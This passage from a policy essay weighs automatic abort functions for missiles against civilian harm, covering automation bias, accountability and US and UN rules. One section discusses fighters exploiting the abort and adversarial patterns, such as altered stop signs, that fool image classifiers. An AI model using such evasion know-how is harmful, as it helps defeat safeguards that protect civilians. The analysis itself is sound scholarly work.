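Staying close to civilians is harder to counter because the civilians are real. Article 51 forbids using them as shields, but under the same article a breach by one side does not release the other from its duties towards them. If the planners knew about the civilians, they should already have weighed the expected harm. If a civilian arrives after launch and the weapon diverts, it has not been tricked, and a human crew might have had to divert it too.

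A crew can decide that one passer-by is not enough reason to abandon a strike on an officer directing artillery, but a weapon with a simple fixed rule diverts for anybody. A fighter could exploit this by keeping people moving around him. They would be in danger whenever the software missed them, which would happen one time in ten at 90 per cent recall and almost half the time at 54.5 per cent. This is the most serious form of the objection, because an abort meant to protect civilians would strengthen the reason fighters already have to endanger them, since human crews also divert but less predictably.

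Enemies could also use patterns that fool software but mean little to people. Galliott and Scholz describe a dispute from 2017 and 2018 in which one team altered stop signs so that an image classifier classified every one as a 45 mph speed sign. Another team found that detectors, which must first locate the sign in the whole scene, still recognised the same signs every time. Galliott and Scholz conclude that a pattern able to defeat a detector from any angle, at any distance and in any light is hard to conceive of, though they want more research. But a fighter would benefit even from a pattern that worked only once, from the direction of the incoming missile.

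More recent tests of cars show that ordinary clothing can accidentally hide a person from a machine. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from an American road-safety institute, warns that clothes which make pedestrians stand out to drivers may make them invisible to automatic braking. AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), a test of four cars by the American motoring association, found that high-visibility clothing at night had effects ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. These cars are not missile seekers, but the results suggest that unusual patterns can cause detection failures outside the laboratory too.

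Galliott and Scholz plan to share the code and training pictures, which would help enemies as well as testers find such weaknesses. Their plan therefore depends on governments updating the weapons already in storage, not just new ones.

Deception is a good reason to expect an automatic abort to waste some of the attacker's missiles. It is a weaker reason to leave the function out, because an abort triggered by a false red cross usually wastes one missile, while a missile without the function will not turn away from a real red cross.

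### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

Automatic systems already take control in the last seconds before a collision. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), for example, compares a fighter's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground. It protects a pilot who is distracted or unconscious, but the pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog.

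The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, presumably a later count. The laboratory also says that 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. The recorded saves are better evidence than the 98 per cent figure, which describes the system's capability rather than its record across the fleet.

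Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter fleet, requires the system to activate only when needed to prevent a collision, but this is a design rule, not a measured rate of unwanted pull-ups. The rule favours acting late, because most pilots flying low will climb in time by themselves. A weapon could also wait until the last moment it can still reach clear ground, so that a passer-by has time to leave the lethal circle. But every second it waits reduces how far it can divert.

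We can infer little from Auto GCAS about how reliably a machine would detect bystanders. Hills do not move, engineers map them in advance, and nobody disguises them. An aircraft can nearly always climb safely, whereas a diverted missile has to land somewhere. The pilot's override also works because he is in the aircraft, while a drone operator's objection can arrive too late. Auto GCAS does show that an air force will let a machine overrule a trained person in the last seconds, and that this has saved lives. Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows crews still maintaining it on F-16s, and Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, expects it eventually to protect more than 3,200 F-35s.

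### Cars that brake for pedestrians

Automatic braking for pedestrians is a closer match to an automatic abort because the machine has to recognise a person. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports that cars with the system had 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but that the system made no difference at night on unlit roads.

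A larger study, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), found a smaller benefit. It was produced by PARTS, a joint project of carmakers and the US government, and used data on 98 million vehicles and crash reports from 16 states. Pedestrian braking cut injury crashes with people outside vehicles, including cyclists, by 8.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 3.6 to 13.2 per cent). Some drivers may have switched the system off, which would make it look less effective than it is. Automatic braking cut crashes into the vehicle in front by 49 per cent. Machines seem to be much better at avoiding cars than at avoiding people, perhaps because cars are larger and look more alike from behind.

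The results on a test track look far better. By day, the cars in the AAA test avoided a dummy in high-visibility clothing 95 per cent of the time at 25 mph. At night, avoidance rose from 0 per cent in 2019 to 60 per cent in 2025. The track result and the crash reduction measure different things, since drivers brake in time for many pedestrians without help. Similarly, with missiles, if the software mostly finds people the crew would have noticed anyway, 90 per cent recall will reduce deaths by far less than 90 per cent.

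Unwanted braking also causes harm. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, is investigating false activations in Daimler trucks after 347 reports, including 24 crashes. Consumer Reports (2026) describes a Hyundai recall after 376 reports of premature braking, with four rear-end crashes and four injuries. Neither case is limited to braking for pedestrians, and complaints do not give a rate, because nobody knows how many activations went unreported. (Most complaints about Tesla's "phantom braking" concern its driver-assistance functions, which the regulator treats separately, according to The Brake Report.)

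Measuring how reliable an automatic abort is requires checking a sample of its activations. In a field study for NHTSA, 150 trucks with collision-avoidance systems drove more than 3 million miles, and researchers analysed 6,000 activations for reliability. Armed forces could run automatic abort software on recordings of past strikes and check its activations in the same way.

Carmakers face the same choice as the commander, between missing people and raising false alarms. Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking, automakers say* (2024) reports that carmakers expect a stricter US rule on automatic braking to cause more unwanted braking. Gong and Wang's *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations* (2026) notes that false alarms in city buses cause harsh stops and can make people less willing to accept the system.

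Cars have most of the advantages over missiles. At 25 mph, a car closes on a pedestrian at 11 metres per second, and the pedestrian is near enough to appear large to its sensors. The missile in the example closes 27 times as fast, and a person appears as only a few pixels. A car can brake for anyone, but a missile may have to ignore two fighters and divert for a third person. Infrared seekers should give missiles an advantage on dark roads, where the car systems in the 2022 study made no difference. After a false alarm, a car can usually drive on within a few seconds, but a diverted missile is lost and explodes somewhere else.

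## What is left for the human to decide?

An automatic abort moves much of the human work from the flight to the minutes before launch. Without one, the operator watches the target, recognises a bystander and steers the missile away. With one, he and his commander have to decide in advance what the weapon should do about people who may never turn up. For a strike on two fighters loading a lorry, they would have to settle at least the following:

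1. Whom the weapon should expect to find at the target.
2. Who else should make it divert: anyone at all, or only a child or a marked ambulance.
3. How sure the software has to be before it diverts.
4. Where the missile may come down, in order of preference, and what it should do if people occupy all of those places.
5. Whether it should strike or divert when darkness or dust blinds the detector.
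6. Who may overrule it, and until how many seconds before impact.

The third item, the threshold, determines how many weapons the force will waste for each bystander it spares. The commander who approved the strike should choose it, rather than whoever loads the software, because he knows what the target is worth. Someone who has looked at the ground recently should decide the fourth item.

Nobody has time to make six decisions about one lorry in a hurried attack, so a force would need default settings. A sensible default is to divert the missile if any unexpected person appears, and a commander who wants a looser rule should have to say so. The crew could then read the change back to the commander, as crews already do with an alternate impact point.

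Crews also have to know which settings are in force. A crew that takes over a drone at a shift change may believe the automatic abort is on when the previous crew has switched it off. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the main US policy on such weapons, requires clear feedback on a system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 edition listed failures between human and machine among the causes of unintended attacks.

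After a strike, someone has to review the logs, including those from strikes that were not aborted. Reviewing only the aborts would reveal the false alarms but none of the bystanders the software missed. In the earlier example of 1,000 launches, the weapons aborted 67 times and missed two bystanders, so a reviewer would have to check the other 933 strikes to find those two. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft US law that would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central register of failures and near misses. For a weapon that can abort automatically, the records would also need to include the reason it did not abort.

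Another part of the bill would have the Pentagon assess whether using AI erodes essential military skills. A crew could easily lose the skill of diverting a missile by hand if a computer nearly always did it first.

### An override in the last three seconds

An operator who can overrule the computer still loses control near impact. If a bystander appears 3 seconds before impact and the operator needs 2 seconds to respond, the satellite delay in the earlier example makes his command arrive half a second after the explosion.

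A fighter crew with a direct link does slightly better, because its command takes effect with 1 second left. The computer took half a second to detect the bystander and has by then been turning the missile for 1.5 seconds, so the missile is 22.5 metres off its original path and moving sideways at 30 metres per second. Even if it turned back as hard as it could, it would land more than 40 metres from the target.

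People therefore control those seconds only through the settings they chose before launch. Earlier in the flight, an operator can still usefully override the computer, either by ordering an abort it has not started or by cancelling one it has. Anyone in the crew should be able to order an abort at any time, because a late order usually does no more harm than no order. Cancelling an abort sends the missile back towards a person the software has detected, so it makes sense to allow this only for someone the commander has named, and only before a set cut-off. In the satellite example, the cut-off would be 6 seconds before impact. The screen should show when it has passed, or the operator may keep pressing a button that no longer works.

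### Trusting the computer too much

In an experiment published in 1999 by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people carried out a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the instruments for them. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed events that it failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice even though correct readings from other instruments contradicted it. People without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

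Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Programmed to Obey*, the Israeli legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) report the criticism that it can make human control over military AI merely nominal, because people defer to whatever the machine recommends. False labels did not sway the Australian cadets, but the cadets were looking at one clearly visible person. An operator with an automatic abort may instead be tempted to take the absence of an alarm as proof that the street is empty.

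The software's mistakes are rare, which makes this worse. In the example of 1,000 launches, an operator without the software has 20 bystanders to find. If the software finds 18, only two are left for him, or one in every 500 launches. The luggage experiment showed that people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Even a conscientious operator could watch for years without finding a bystander the software had missed.

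Simulator sessions in which the software is set to miss someone would help, because they give the crew a reason to keep looking. An observer who searches the picture without the computer's markings would also help.

### Bolder launches

Commanders can rely too much on the computer as well. If a safeguard stops a share *c* of the deaths that would otherwise occur, a share 1 − *c* remains. The safeguard loses its whole benefit if the number of bystanders in the path of weapons rises by a factor of

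1/(1 − c).

If an automatic abort spares 50 per cent of the bystanders at risk, a commander who approves strikes that endanger twice as many people cancels its benefit. At 90 per cent, the strikes would have to endanger ten times as many, so a very good abort leaves a much wider margin than a mediocre one.

The share *c* must be compared with what crews already achieve. In the earlier example, an operator with an agile missile that flies for 30 seconds saves 36 per cent of bystanders, so 640 in every 1,000 die. An onboard computer would detect some of the people he overlooks and some who arrive too late for him to respond, but it would also give him a reason to stop watching. The table uses two detection rates from the previous section.

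| Arrangement | Deaths per 1,000 bystanders | Rise in bystanders that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 640 | – |
| Computer finds 90%, operator keeps watching | 139 | 4.6 times |
| Computer finds 90%, operator stops watching | 175 | 3.7 times |
| Computer finds 54.5%, operator keeps watching | 337 | 1.9 times |
| Computer finds 54.5%, operator stops watching | 500 | 1.3 times |

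With the good detector, it hardly matters whether the operator keeps watching, and commanders would have to become reckless to undo the gain. With the weaker one, the automatic abort becomes useless if the operator stops paying attention and the commander accepts 30 per cent more bystanders. The figures for an operator who keeps watching are probably optimistic, because they assume that he and the computer miss different people, when someone in a brown coat beside a wall is hard for both to see.

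Nobody has published evidence that commanders would approve riskier strikes if missiles could be redirected in flight. An armed force could find out by counting how many bystanders appear per 100 launches before and after it introduces redirection. If the number rose from two to five with similar targets, commanders would probably be approving strikes they used to refuse. The simplest protection is to approve a strike only if it would be acceptable without a post-launch abort, a rule that follows from US doctrine on such aborts.

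### Supporters and critics of a weapon that refuses

Galliott and Scholz see MinAI as an addition to human judgement, because it puts AI into weapons without letting AI choose whom to kill.

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, defends autonomous weapons more broadly. Critics say that using these weapons is unlawful because they cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. Wood replies that the legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants governs how people use weapons, so it cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future autonomous weapons. He adds that autonomous weapons are usually defined as those that select and engage targets by themselves once someone activates them, and that this definition already covers many loitering and self-guided munitions.

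Wood's reasoning also limits what an automatic abort can excuse. If legality depends on how a weapon is used, a commander has to ask whether the detector works at the place and time of the strike. A missile whose software cannot detect people at dusk is still a lawful weapon, but its automatic abort gives the commander no reason to accept more risk at dusk.

Shany and Shereshevsky object to fully autonomous weapons even assuming the weapons would follow the law better than people do. The laws of war permit attacks on legitimate targets but do not require them, so a soldier can let a lawful target live. Shany and Shereshevsky regard this freedom to hold back as fundamental to human dignity, and fear that autonomous weapons would systematically use as much force as the law allows.

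Most of this objection does not apply to a weapon that can only abort, because it can only reduce the force people ordered. But it aborts only for reasons on its list. If one of the fighters at the lorry is a boy of about 15 with a rifle, the law may still permit the strike, and the weapon would not abort because it would detect no red cross or signal of surrender. An operator might want to spare him, or at least ask his commander. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument therefore strongly supports keeping a manual abort beside the automatic one. It gives hardly any support to a button for cancelling the computer's abort, since operators don't need that button to show mercy.

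The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Its position, published in 2021, also calls for effective human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate a weapon in time. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the current US directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability concerns about such weapons. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

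Neither the Red Cross nor Human Rights Watch appears to have published a separate position on automatic aborts. They mainly object to weapons that choose their own targets, and a missile with an automatic abort can leave that choice to people. But the Red Cross's concern about predictability still applies. An operator who fires an ordinary missile at a lorry knows roughly where it will explode, whereas with an automatic abort he knows only a list of places where it might. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports a similar demand from Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command. He told a conference that year that people need confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". A short, recently checked list of crash points would do much to meet both concerns.

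The demand for timely intervention is harder to meet, because a human cannot intervene in time during the last three seconds of flight. Taken literally, the demand would rule out most missiles, with or without an automatic abort. A more workable reading is that people must be able to intervene for as long as doing so can still change where the weapon lands.

A better reason for suspicion is that a government might use an automatic abort to justify a weapon that also chooses its own targets. The abort would be a weak safeguard in such a weapon, because software that has mistaken a school bus for a troop carrier is unlikely to recognise the bus a few seconds later. MinAI avoids this problem because a person chooses the target, and people and software tend to make different mistakes.

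### Who answers for a failure?

The directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. What counts as careless depends on how the automatic abort failed.

When the weapon fails to abort and a bystander dies, the commander's blame depends on why he approved the strike. If the strike would have been acceptable with an ordinary missile, he has not necessarily done anything wrong. If he approved it only because the weapon was supposed to turn away, and he had test results showing that it can't detect people in the dark, the fault is largely his. An operator who saw the bystander with ten seconds left and waited for the computer to act is as much at fault as he would be without a computer. If the bystander appeared with three seconds left, the operator could do nothing, and it would be unfair to blame him because he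 had an override.

A wrong abort can kill people too, for instance when the missile was meant to stop a rocket launcher that is firing on a town. The commander accepted some false alarms when he chose the threshold, but as Venkat and Anjali's drone tests showed, a detector can raise far more false alarms in a new place than its threshold was meant to allow. The maker should answer for the result if it knew of such a problem and kept quiet, and the force should answer for it if it never tested the weapon outside its own test range.

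The hardest case is a diversion that kills somebody. A planner who chose a car park as the diversion point from an old photograph was careless. But if he had checked it an hour earlier, and the software classified it as empty because it missed a family sitting in the shade, then perhaps nobody was careless, even though the missile killed a family in a place nobody wanted to attack.

That leaves the state, which Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes responsible for everything its armed forces do. But it owes compensation under that article only for violations, and an honest mistake may not be one. Shany and Shereshevsky leave responsibility outside their argument, but they list other scholars' proposals, including liability for commanders or developers and a system of "war torts" proposed by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof. A tort is a civil wrong for which someone owes compensation,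 so a family would not have to prove that anyone committed a crime. This suits the car park case well, because the state chose the weapon and its settings, holds the log, and can pay without first finding a culprit.

US policy is also reducing the maker's influence after delivery. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, requires contract clauses that stop companies from disabling or materially modifying AI systems the armed forces use, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. The AI company Anthropic had wanted a contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. AP reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use it for any purpose the Pentagon deemed lawful, and the dispute went to court. A maker can still build an automatic abort into a missile,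 but under the memorandum's clauses it could hardly change the threshold later. Responsibility for the settings should then lie with the government that controls them.

### The American rules in late 2026

US policy does not require a human to approve every attack, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Many people believe it does, including a colonel responsible for defences against drones, who said so in 2021 and whom the paper calls "simply wrong". Directive 3000.09, in force since 2012 and last revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not prohibit any particular weapon, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters when the revision came out (Breaking Defense, 2023).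 Some autonomous weapons must pass a senior review, but officials would not say which ones had passed (DefenseScoop, 2023).

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. A missile that can only turn away from a target chosen by people would probably not meet that definition, though the directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition.

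According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September 2026. No new edition had appeared publicly by early December, though the department may have revised the text without announcing it. Senator Ruben Gallego had warned in June that such a short timetable could endanger American troops and their allies (DefenseScoop, 2026).

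In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine describes the future and the official described the present. An automatic abort fits the doctrine's description exactly and is a much safer starting point than an automatic attack.

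The same doctrine contains new material on reducing civilian harm, which a Joint Staff spokesperson called a key update. But the Pentagon had cut most of the staff who prevent and investigate civilian casualties, and was only considering restoring some of the posts. Written guidance is a poor substitute for those staff. Someone would have to check those 933 strikes, and they are the obvious people to do it.

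The Senate bill that Liang describes would go further than the directive. It would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have failsafes that enable manual control. This last requirement is hard to reconcile with an automatic abort, which is meant for moments when manual control is too slow. The drafters could fix this by accepting a diversion to a crash point that people approved beforehand. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had not agreed on a final text by 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

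Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027. Its mission stresses large numbers of inexpensive unmanned weapons. That could make automatic aborts easier to accept, because a false alarm that wastes a cheap drone costs far less than one that wastes a cruise missile. But designers trying to save money might first remove the camera and computer that detect bystanders, which would prevent these aborts.

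### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. A group of government experts has two more years to develop an instrument, and will also recommend whether it should be binding. The group's mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

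Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so one objection can block them. The Red Cross said it regretted the outcome and pointed to a resolution from a month earlier in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible.

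The United States and Israel are also the two countries best known for diverting missiles to spare civilians, and the experts would need their practical experience to word the rules on human control after launch. Requiring a human to approve every change of target or impact point would forbid an automatic abort in the seconds when only a computer is fast enough, but letting the weapon change its aim freely would allow it to select a new target. The instrument could avoid both problems by allowing a weapon to turn away automatically, but only to places that people have approved, and by requiring a human decision before it attacks anything else.
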